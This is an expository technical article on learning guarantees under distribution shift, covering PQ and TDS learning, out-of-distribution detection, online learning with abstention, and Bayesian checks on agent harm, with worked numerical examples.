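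The regime check can miss a change. In one test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. The question text was unchanged, so none of the questions counted as unknown, and the system still answered about 60% of them.

Monitors that assess each question separately also miss changes in label frequencies, because each question still resembles earlier ones. Monitors based on confidence or on the internal representation detected at most 1% of these changes. When the shift was complete, comparing the frequencies of predicted labels with their earlier values detected 95% of changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 questions. However, the false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

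An alarm does not make the remaining answers safe. MMLU is a set of exam questions that the models often got wrong with high confidence. On it, switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of test streams above the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a dataset where half of the requests matched none of the specific options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

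In an unknown regime, a certified threshold therefore guarantees nothing without a further assumption. Refusing every question prevents errors, and some learners that may refuse individual inputs have guarantees for arbitrary Q. A limit on the density ratio would also bound the rate of wrong answers. If a system answers 60% of questions in a known regime and 5% of those answers are wrong, it gives a wrong answer to 3% of all questions. In a new regime where the correct answers stay the same and no question is more than 5 times as probable, it would give a wrong answer to at most 15% of all questions.

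## Learners that may refuse an input or a whole test set

The limits on learning for an arbitrary Q apply to learners that must answer every input. A learner that may refuse can avoid errors on inputs whose labels it cannot infer from its training data. But it could avoid every error by refusing everything, so a useful guarantee has to limit refusals as well as errors.

In the three-kinds example, a hospital could refuse some kinds of scan and send them to a radiologist.

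| Kinds refused | Refused under P | Refused under Q | Wrong answers, share of all scans under Q | Wrong answers, share of answered scans under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Rare | 1% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Rare and unusual | 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Refusing rare scans removes more than three quarters of the errors under Q, and would have meant refusing very few scans under P. The hospital can do this because it knows which scans are rare, but a learner has to use labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q to work out what to refuse.

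### Why the learner needs inputs from Q

Permission to refuse inputs is not enough if the learner knows nothing about Q. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with rules that flag every number in some range. Suppose such a rule flags dangerous spot widths, and all 10,000 labelled scans from P are harmless. Any dangerous range must lie in a gap between neighbouring widths in the sample, but it could be in any gap. Q might produce only widths in that range, so the learner would have to refuse widths in every gap, which means nearly every scan.

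With 1,000 unlabelled scans from Q, the learner can refuse every gap that contains more than 10 of them and call everything else harmless. The dangerous range lies within a single gap, so at most 10 of the 1,000 scans get a wrong answer. If Q is the same as P, a gap rarely contains more than 10 scans, so the learner refuses almost nothing.

### PQ learning

PQ learning turns this into a general definition. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and produces a classifier together with a rule that decides which inputs to refuse. It PQ-learns a class H if, for every P, every Q and every target in H, with probability at least 1 − δ over both samples,

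Pr_P[refused] + Pr_Q[answered and wrong] ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is 15.5%, 4.5% and 10.5% for the three options in the table, so refusing only rare scans does best. The definition requires the target to be the same under P and Q, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

The definition limits refusals under P because no learner can promise to refuse few inputs under every Q. If Q produces only inputs that P never does, the learner may have to refuse them all. But a limit under P also implies one under Q, in two ways:

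- The refusal rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance. If the hospital refuses only rare scans, this gives 1% + 40% = 41%, while the true rate is 20%.
- Among inputs whose density ratio is at most B, the learner refuses inputs with a total probability under Q of at most B times the refusal rate under P. With B = 20 this gives 20%, which is exact here.

### The Rejectron algorithm

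Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the labelled examples leave the answer open.

1. Choose a classifier h in H that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search H for another rule c that also fits all of them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from Q, counting only inputs not yet refused.
3. If there is such a rule, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
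4. Otherwise stop, and answer all remaining inputs with h.

The algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of the sample from Q in each round, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When it stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of that sample, because the target fits the labelled examples and would otherwise have served as c. The algorithm never refuses a labelled example, since c and h agree on all of them. It therefore refuses few new inputs from P, by an argument like the one for infinite classes.

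For a class of VC dimension d, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the refusal rate under P is at most ε* and the error under Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The class of about a million rules over 20 yes/no features has VC dimension 20. For δ = 0.05, about 930,000 labelled examples and the same number of unlabelled inputs guarantee at most 5% refusals under P and 10% errors under Q. The finite-class bound requires only about 340 examples for a 5% error under P. Some of the difference comes from loose constants, but some is unavoidable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε* shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), while an ordinary PAC bound shrinks in proportion to d/n.

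Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 uncommon kinds of scan, each with probability 0.0001 under P and 0.01 under Q. Exactly one of these kinds is dangerous, and all other scans are harmless. About 37 of the 100 kinds will be missing from 10,000 labelled scans. If the dangerous kind is among them, the learner can refuse all 37, which means refusing 0.37% of scans under P, or call them all harmless, which gives wrong answers on 1% of scans under Q. Without a shift, calling them harmless would cause errors on only 0.01% of scans. Now suppose there are 40,000 labelled scans and 200 uncommon kinds, each with probability 0.000025 under P and 0.005 under Q. About 74 kinds will be missing, and refusing them all means refusing 0.18% of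 scans under P. Four times as many labelled scans therefore only halve the share that the learner refuses.

### When no rule is perfect

Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker if no rule in H is right everywhere. Suppose ten kinds of scan each have probability 1% under P and 10% under Q. One of them is dangerous but is wrongly labelled harmless in the training data. The correct rule disagrees with only 1% of the labels under P and none under Q. The learner cannot identify the mislabelled kind, even with more examples. It can refuse all ten kinds, which make up 10% of scans under P, or answer them all and be wrong on 10% of scans under Q.

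In general, if the best rule has error η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that refusals under P and errors under Q add up to less than √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is 3.5%. Rejectron's guarantee also grows in proportion to √η, but its constants are large. With η = 1% and unlimited data, the guarantee allows errors on about 30% of inputs under Q and refusals on about 57% of inputs under P. The user must also know η in advance. Random label noise is less harmful, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong by a known margin. The learner can then use a larger sample to correct the labels before running Rejectron.

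### An experiment with handwritten letters

A second version, URejectron, needs no labels to decide what to refuse. It searches for pairs of rules that agree on the inputs from P but disagree on many from Q. It works with any separately trained classifier, but it may refuse inputs which that classifier would have labelled correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on images of eight lower-case letters, with 56,000 images for training. They trained a model to tell whether an input came from P or Q, and refused the inputs that looked most like Q. Half of each test set came from P. The rest was capital letters in one set and, in the other, 3,000 almost identical copies of one misclassified image per letter, as a spammer might produce. At a suitable threshold, the method refused few inputs from P and had a low error rate on each test set.

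They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from P alone when to refuse.

| Images | SelectiveNet refused | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters from P | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Test set with repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet did very well on capitals but failed on the repeated errors. Each copy looks as ordinary as the original, so only the number of copies shows that something is wrong. The 76.8% error rate may refer to the repeated images alone. It cannot describe the whole mixed test set, because half of that set came from P, where SelectiveNet made almost no errors. With these refusal rates, at most about 48% of its answers on the whole set could have been wrong.

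Refusals can also be harmful when they fall mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might refuse many of the dark-skinned faces, which would make its error rate look good but leave the software of little use to dark-skinned people. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all. They also warn that developers could use the option to refuse as an excuse not to collect representative data.

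### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule in H with the fewest errors on any given dataset, a task that is computationally hard even for simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans and colleagues look for faster algorithms by allowing a cruder kind of refusal. A TDS learner receives the same two samples, and either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

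- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier's error under Q is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could reject everything. Without soundness, it could ignore Q.

For example, a learner that classifies spots by a width threshold can meet both conditions. Suppose the widest harmless spot in the training sample measures 5.9 millimetres and the narrowest dangerous one 6.1. A learner that sets its threshold at 6 can be wrong only about spots between 5.9 and 6.1, so it accepts if few of the unlabelled scans from Q fall in that range. With enough training examples, the range has a low probability under P, so the learner accepts when Q is the same as P. A PQ learner could use the same range but refuse only the spots inside it.

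Klivans and colleagues call the set of inputs whose label is still uncertain the disagreement region. The same test works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin when P is Gaussian, meaning that the features are independent standard normal variables. It becomes impractical for halfspaces that give almost every input the same label. If only one input in a billion is positive, the sample probably contains no positive example, and the boundary could lie in any direction. The disagreement region is then so large that the test needs a number of examples exponential in the number of features.

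### Comparing moments

A second test compares the moments of the two distributions, which are the averages of products of features, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃. It works as follows for moments up to degree k:

1. Estimate all these moments under Q, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from its value under P.
2. Otherwise fit the best polynomial of degree k to the labelled examples, and classify each input by the polynomial's sign.

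The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If enough moments of P and Q match, two polynomials that are close on average under P are also close under Q. The target is usually not a polynomial, so the proof requires each rule in H to lie between two polynomials, one never above it and one never below it, that are close on average under P. These bounds hold for every input, including those that P never produces.

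For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, Klivans and colleagues combine the tests. If the training sample contains both labels, they locate the boundary precisely and check the disagreement region. If it contains only one label, they use moments to confirm that this label also dominates under Q.

A learner that matches moments can reject a whole test set because of a few extreme inputs. Suppose the average square of a feature is 1 under P. If the feature's value changes to 100 in 0.1% of inputs, that average rises to about 11, and the learner rejects the test set.

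Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace the comparison with a weaker check that no polynomial of limited degree has a much larger average square under Q than under P. If one does, they find a threshold above which nearly all inputs are outliers, remove the inputs above it, and check again. The removed regions contain few inputs from P, so a PQ learner can refuse inputs that fall in them. A TDS learner built the same way accepts test sets whose total variation distance from P is on the order of ε.

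In the table of running times below, v is the number of features. O hides constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithmic ones. "Random bits" are yes/no features set by independent fair coin tosses.

| Class of rules | Inputs under P | TDS learning | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, one of them perfect | Gaussian | v^O(log(1/ε)) | v^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces, none perfect | Gaussian or random bits | v^Õ(1/ε²) | v^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
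| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | v^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) | v^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | v^O(log(s/ε)) | v^O(log(s/ε)) |

For a fixed ε, all these running times are polynomial in v, but some are far too long to be practical. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, v^(1/ε²) is about 10¹³⁰, ignoring the hidden factors. The corresponding figure for decision trees of size 10 is about a million.

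### Classes that become harder to learn

Some classes take far longer to learn with these guarantees than in ordinary PAC learning. Klivans and colleagues give two examples, convex sets under a Gaussian P and monotone rules on random bits. A rule is monotone if switching a feature on never changes the label from positive to negative. For a fixed ε, PAC learners for these classes need time of about 2^√v, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, while TDS learners need time exponential in v.

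A version of the birthday argument explains the difference for monotone rules. With 1,000 features there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. Let Q be uniform over 10⁵⁰ of them, chosen at random. Almost certainly, no chosen input can be turned into another just by switching features on, so any labelling of the chosen inputs fits some monotone rule. A sample of 10²⁴ inputs from Q will probably contain no repeats, and so looks just like a sample from P. Completeness then requires the learner to accept the sample. But the training sample will almost certainly contain no information about the labels of the chosen inputs, so the learner can only guess them.

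### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that output a number instead of a label. Error is the root mean square difference between prediction and truth. If the learner accepts, its error under Q is at most the lowest error any network in the class achieves under P, plus λ (the smallest total error a single network achieves across P and Q), plus ε.

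When the inputs under P are bounded and meet a further condition on their moments, the learner takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which map any input smoothly to a value between 0 and 1. For a single ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the time is exponential in 1/ε. For deeper networks whose units may compute any function of limited steepness, the time is exponential in 1/ε and the number of units in the first hidden layer, and grows even faster with depth. The method makes no assumption about the inputs under Q, but the labels there must not be too extreme.

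The learner returns a polynomial rather than a network trained in the usual way. It fits the polynomial with a kernel method that avoids listing every term. The guarantee covers only that polynomial, so a hospital could not use it to certify a network it already has.

### Turning a rejected test set into refused inputs

These fast algorithms all restrict P. For an arbitrary P, refusing single inputs and rejecting whole sets turn out to be about equally difficult.

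A PQ learner can easily be converted into a learner that accepts or rejects a whole test set. The new learner rejects the test set if the PQ learner refuses more than 2ε of the sample from Q, and otherwise accepts it and answers every input. When P and Q are the same, the PQ learner refuses at most about ε of the sample, so the new learner accepts. When the new learner accepts, its error is at most about 3ε, even if it gets every input the PQ learner would have refused wrong.

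The reverse is harder, because rejecting a whole test set does not show which inputs are unusual. Klivans and colleagues solved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026). Suppose a TDS learner examines 100 unlabelled inputs at a time, and accepts 99% of the time if they all come from P but 39% of the time if they all come from Q. If the inputs from P are replaced one by one with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by 60 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.6 points. With the other 99 inputs fixed at suitable values, the learner's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether the remaining input came from P or Q.

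The algorithm uses such indications to sort inputs into regions. It runs the TDS learner again on the inputs in each region and keeps dividing a region until one of three things happens.

- The TDS learner accepts the inputs in the region. The algorithm then answers them with the classifier that the learner produced there.
- The region contains almost no inputs from P. The algorithm refuses everything in it, which costs little under P.
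- The region contains almost no inputs from Q. The algorithm may answer anything, because errors there hardly matter under Q.

Inputs within a region keep their relative frequencies, so the errors in the regions add up to the error under Q. Standard methods for combining weak indications would instead reweight individual inputs, and a TDS learner that accepted a reweighted sample would guarantee a low error only under the reweighted version of Q.

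Known hardness results carry over through this equivalence. In 2021 Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to a problem researchers believe is hard even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of halfspaces for an arbitrary P is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning intersections of even two halfspaces.

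Conjunctions, such as the million rules about scans, are easy to PAC-learn. But TDS learning them for an arbitrary P is at least as hard as PAC learning rules that flag any input that satisfies at least one of several conjunctions, which is another long-standing open problem. The obstacle in these cases is computing time, since Rejectron needs only a moderate number of examples.

### Asking for labels

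Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. For a halfspace through the origin, the learner draws random inputs from a Gaussian distribution and asks for their labels, which are +1 or −1. It then multiplies each input by its label and averages the results to estimate the direction of the halfspace's weight vector. Once this estimate is close enough, the learner can correctly classify every input far from the boundary.

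But P may produce only inputs close to the boundary. The learner rescales the training inputs so that a reasonable share of them lie far from the boundary, learns to answer those, and repeats this on the rest. With v features, each round answers at least 1/(4v) of the remaining inputs. For 20 features, fewer than 300 rounds leave at most 2.5% of the training inputs unanswered. If training succeeds, every answer is correct, so the same classifier works for any Q and the learner needs no unlabelled inputs from Q.

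The paper's introduction describes only queries within the support of P, but the formal definition and the algorithm allow queries about any input. This matters in practice because a radiologist who can label real scans could be asked about a random combination of pixel values, which may have no correct label.

### A stricter criterion for accepting

If no rule is perfect, the usual soundness condition allows an accepted classifier an error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest error of any rule in H under P. For example, if P and Q are identical and the best rule has an error of 5%, then λ is 10% and the learner may accept a classifier with an error of about 15%, although an ordinary learner could get close to 5%.

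Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a condition that involves no labels from Q. The learner may accept a classifier h only if, for every rule f in H,

Pr_Q[h ≠ f] ≤ error_P(f) + ε.

Applying this to the rule that achieves λ limits the error under Q to λ + ε, or about 10% in the example. If some rule in H is perfect under both distributions, opt and λ are both zero and the two limits are the same. The classifier may have to make random choices.

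An efficient learner that meets the new condition can be converted into an efficient ordinary learner that gets close to opt under P, though with a larger ε. Lower bounds for ordinary learning therefore also apply to learners that meet the condition. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, Stavropoulos derives a lower bound of v^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, where Ω hides a constant factor. The best known upper bound is v^Õ(1/ε²), the same as before.

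He also shows that the number of examples needed depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its rules can match random labels on a sample from P. For some classes, this number is far larger than in ordinary learning. The new condition does not remove λ, so a learner can still accept a test set whose labels have changed.

### Practical detectors

Most practical detectors of out-of-distribution inputs use no sample from Q. They give each input a score, such as the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts, and refuse inputs that score below a threshold. A developer can set the threshold so that the detector refuses about 5% of new inputs from P. This limits refusals under P, as PQ learning does, but it does not limit errors under Q, because a classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong label. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in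 which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed all ten of the adversarial-input detectors they examined.

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when an out-of-distribution detector can have a PAC guarantee. Their learner sees only labelled examples of known classes, but it must classify new inputs from those classes and recognise inputs from unknown ones, nearly as well as the best rule in the hypothesis class H would. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including some in which known and unknown classes can produce the same input. For example, a blurred scan might show either a known disease or a new one. Whether it is better to refuse blurred scans depends on how often the new disease produces them, which the learner cannot estimate because its training data contain no cases of that disease.

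Fang and colleagues also find that detection can be learnable if the classes do not overlap, there are only finitely many inputs, and H is rich enough. With a restricted H, the best rule may have to accept more errors of one kind to reduce another, and the right balance again depends on the unknown inputs.

PQ and TDS learners avoid these impossibility results because they see unlabelled inputs from Q and don't have to recognise every new input as new. A PQ learner may label a 15-millimetre spot that P could never have produced, if every threshold that fits the examples gives it the same label. A detector of new diseases cannot rely on such agreement, because none of the known labels would be correct for a new disease.

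### From proven classes to deployed models

The models covered by proven results are still much simpler than those that hospitals and companies use. The fast algorithms cover halfspaces, decision trees and small networks, and usually assume that the inputs under P are Gaussian, are random bits or have similarly well-behaved tails. The pixels of a scan meet none of the simple versions of these assumptions, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

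Rejectron makes no assumptions about P, but its guarantee depends on the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is small for a modern network, ε* falls below 100% only with more than about 156 million labelled examples. Nor can anyone carry out its search exactly for such networks. The version in the letter experiment replaced the search with a single model that distinguishes P from Q, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is not enough for a guarantee in general.

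A hospital could still use that simpler version with its existing classifier. It would need to collect a batch of unlabelled scans first, and a radiologist would have to read the refused ones. To estimate how often the classifier was wrong on the rest, the hospital would need labels for a random sample of those scans.

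## Guarantees for arbitrary sequences with feedback

In online learning, the learner finds out the correct answer after each prediction. A guarantee can then bound the number of mistakes on a whole sequence of inputs without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. The sequence may switch from P to Q without warning, or an adversary may choose it.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose a radiologist checks every scan after the classifier has labelled it, and one of about a million (2²⁰) rules over 20 yes/no features is always right. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses the halving algorithm, a simple method for this situation.

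1. Start with a list of all the rules.
2. Give each scan the label that most rules on the list give it.
3. When the radiologist reveals the correct label, remove every rule that got it wrong.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong too, so the list shrinks by at least half. After 20 mistakes, at most one rule remains. The correct rule never leaves the list, so it is the one that remains, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes. For any finite class H that contains the correct rule, the same argument limits the number of mistakes to log₂|H|.

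For this class, a learner can avoid the slow process of consulting a million rules for every scan. It can start with all 20 features and drop each one that a positive scan lacks. This learner also makes at most 20 mistakes, because every mistake removes at least one feature. No learner can guarantee fewer, because an adversary can show 20 scans that each lack exactly one feature, a different one each time, and contradict every prediction. Some rule in the class will still fit all 20 answers.

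Twenty mistakes in a million scans is an error rate of 0.002%, but the bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one input any number of times before showing one that the learner cannot yet label. A hospital could therefore see no mistakes for years and then 20 in the first 20 scans from a new machine. The bound also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one mistake each.

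### Littlestone dimension

The number of rules can be a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose each rule flags exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible scans. The halving bound is again 20, but a learner that flags nothing until its first mistake makes at most one mistake.

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner. The formal definition uses trees in which each branching point is an input with one branch for each label. For every path down the tree, some rule in the class must give all the labels along it. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. An adversary can force one mistake per level by starting at the top, answering each prediction with a different label and following that label's branch.

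A variant of the halving algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. It predicts the label that would leave the remaining rules with the higher Littlestone dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. Sutherland and Hu (2025) warn in *Online Learning* that this algorithm may be very hard to implement.

Width thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Suppose the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 millimetres. The adversary shows a spot of 5 millimetres and gives it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts. If that label is "dangerous", the threshold is at most 5, and the adversary shows a spot of 2.5 millimetres next. If it is "harmless", the adversary shows one of 7.5. Some threshold always fits all the labels so far, so the learner can be wrong every time. Independent draws from P rarely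 cause this, because few of them fall in the shrinking range where the threshold could still lie.

Limited precision makes the bound finite again. With 10,000 possible widths, one for each micrometre, there are 10,001 different rules, and the halving algorithm makes at most 13 mistakes.

### Saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a stricter kind of online learning for settings where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The learner may say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be accurate, and it may refuse to answer only a limited number of times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case where a mistake incurs infinite loss and a refusal incurs finite loss.

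This kind of learning is useful when a system's own choices determine what it learns. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes that cost 12, 13 and 15, without knowing these costs. It first takes the route that costs 13 and fits a plausible formula to the costs it observes. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent keeps taking the same route and never discovers the cheapest. An agent that recognised which costs its data did not determine would try the route that could still be cheaper.

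For a finite class, a learner can answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Each refusal then eliminates at least one rule, so there are at most |H| − 1 refusals. With the million rules, an adversary can force all 1,048,575 refusals by showing harmless scans in order of how many of the 20 features they have, starting with none. Each scan eliminates only the rule that picks exactly that scan's features, so the learner has to refuse every possible scan except the one with all 20 features.

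Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of refusals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give a method that allows one mistake. The learner refuses whenever at least √|H| of the remaining rules, or 1,024 in the example, disagree with the majority. Each refusal then removes at least 1,024 rules. Otherwise the learner follows the majority, and if that is a mistake, fewer than 1,024 rules remain. It then avoids further mistakes by answering only when all the remaining rules agree. The learner refuses at most about 2,050 times, and adjusting the threshold as it goes lowers this limit to about 1,450. If k mistakes are allowed, the limit on refusals is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

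| Mistakes allowed | Limit on refusals for the million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | about 1,450 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

### Ordinary inputs with adversarial insertions

Many real sequences lie between independent draws and a fully adversarial choice. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of independent draws from a "clean" distribution into which an adversary inserts any number of inputs. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but a refusal to predict counts only if the input was clean. The correct rule belongs to the class and stays the same throughout, so the adversary cannot change any labels.

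If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can limit both its mistakes and its refusals of clean scans, even for thresholds. Suppose there are 10,000 scans. While the range of possible thresholds has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 under the clean distribution, the learner picks the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of that range. Each mistake then at least halves the range's probability, so there are at most 14 mistakes. Once the probability falls below 1 in 10,000, the learner refuses every scan whose width is in the range. On average, it refuses at most one clean scan.

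Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of finite VC dimension d. For T inputs and any β > 0, their learner has

mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), and expected clean refusals ≤ 2T/β.

For thresholds with β = T = 10,000, this allows 32 mistakes and two clean refusals. For an earlier learner, the number of mistakes grew in proportion to d² instead of d.

The task is much harder if the clean distribution is unknown. When the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, Blanchard and colleagues achieve on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean refusals for any 0 ≤ α < 1. They also prove that for each VC dimension there is a class on which no learner can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor. With α = 1/2 and d = 1, mistakes and clean refusals are each on the order of 100 for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 for a million, so both rates fall from about 1% to 0.1%.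 The result still holds, up to constants, if the learner does not see the correct label after refusing.

A guarantee against an adversary that reacts to the learner's behaviour requires a further condition on the class of classifiers. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but their bound contains a term proportional to the fifth power of the number of features. With 20 features, that term is 3.2 million before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee has no practical value for sequences of ordinary length.

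### Errors that cannot be undone

A limit of 20 mistakes helps little if the first one is fatal. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell them apart before making a choice it can't reverse.

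In his research agenda, he proposes that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help or fall back on a safe action. He informally states two theorems. In the first, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent's actions may have permanent consequences, and it cannot start again. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own. According to the theorem, some algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of requests sublinear, so the average of each per step approaches zero.

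Sublinear regret does restrict fatal errors. If a mentor would always choose the good action in Plaut's example, an agent with a 10% chance of choosing the bad one at the start loses 10% of the total reward on average, however long it runs. The probability of such an early error must therefore approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The informal statement gives no figure for this probability in a run of a given length.

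The theorem's main assumption is local generalisation, which means that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In his example, the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray reaches 3 millimetres. The assumption could then fail for an agent that compared spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres only by width. Plaut thinks a better measure would treat them as dissimilar. The theorem also needs standard conditions such as a finite VC or Littlestone dimension.

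In the second theorem, the agent has no mentor. At each step it either commits to the policy it learned in training or abstains, which gives it no reward and no information. Committing earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations but can earn an arbitrarily negative one in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that the reward changes only gradually with distance from familiar situations. For example, if the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, committing at a distance of 3 earns at least −5. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations with limited losses and abstain in more distant ones. It explores further when the planned run is longer, and its regret relative to the best possible policy is sublinear.

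This theorem also assumes that situations are drawn independently from one distribution. A bad decision then reduces reward only once and cannot trap the agent, so the theorem does not cover the choice between the two permanent outcomes.

Experiments by Plaut and his collaborators show how hard it can be to recognise an unfamiliar situation. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent hand over to an expert when it detected something unusual. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at each step. It worked because an agent still playing after a long time had probably missed the coin, and missing it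 did no harm.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before an agent takes it. The check uses a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its posterior probability after some observations is proportional to its prior times the probability it gave to those observations.

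Suppose three theories remain plausible.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |

The average prediction is the sum of the products, 6.7%, which is far too low if B or C is true. The highest prediction, 90%, is safe if one of the three theories is true, but a rule based on it would let any far-fetched theory block an action.

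For independent observations from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues use the theory with the largest product, here B. They assume that the set of theories is countable, that no two theories are identical, and that the true one has a positive prior. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1, so it is eventually the highest. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must predict at least as much harm, because its posterior is no higher. The selected theory's prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm. But the theorem does not establish when this starts to hold, and before then the prediction can be too low. If C were true in the example, the method would estimate the probability of harm at 50% when it is actually 90%.

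An agent's observations are usually not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. Here each theory describes whole sequences of observations, including any changes in their distribution. The posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times its prior. The check therefore keeps more theories than it would for independent observations. It ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. The highest probability of harm predicted by any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

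With α = 0.05, the check would keep A and B but not C, whose posterior is 2% of the total, and the estimate would be 50%. But if the true theory has a prior of 1%, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0005. The check then keeps all three theories, and the bound is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on an agent that chose between ten actions for up to 25 steps, in a simulation where too high a reward caused a fatal explosion. The 1,024 possible reward formulas had equal priors, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. With α near 0, the check rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the check performed much like one based on the average prediction.

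A limit on the risk of each action can also permit a high total risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. With a limit of 10% per action, even a check that used the true formula allowed many deaths.

### When the assumptions fail

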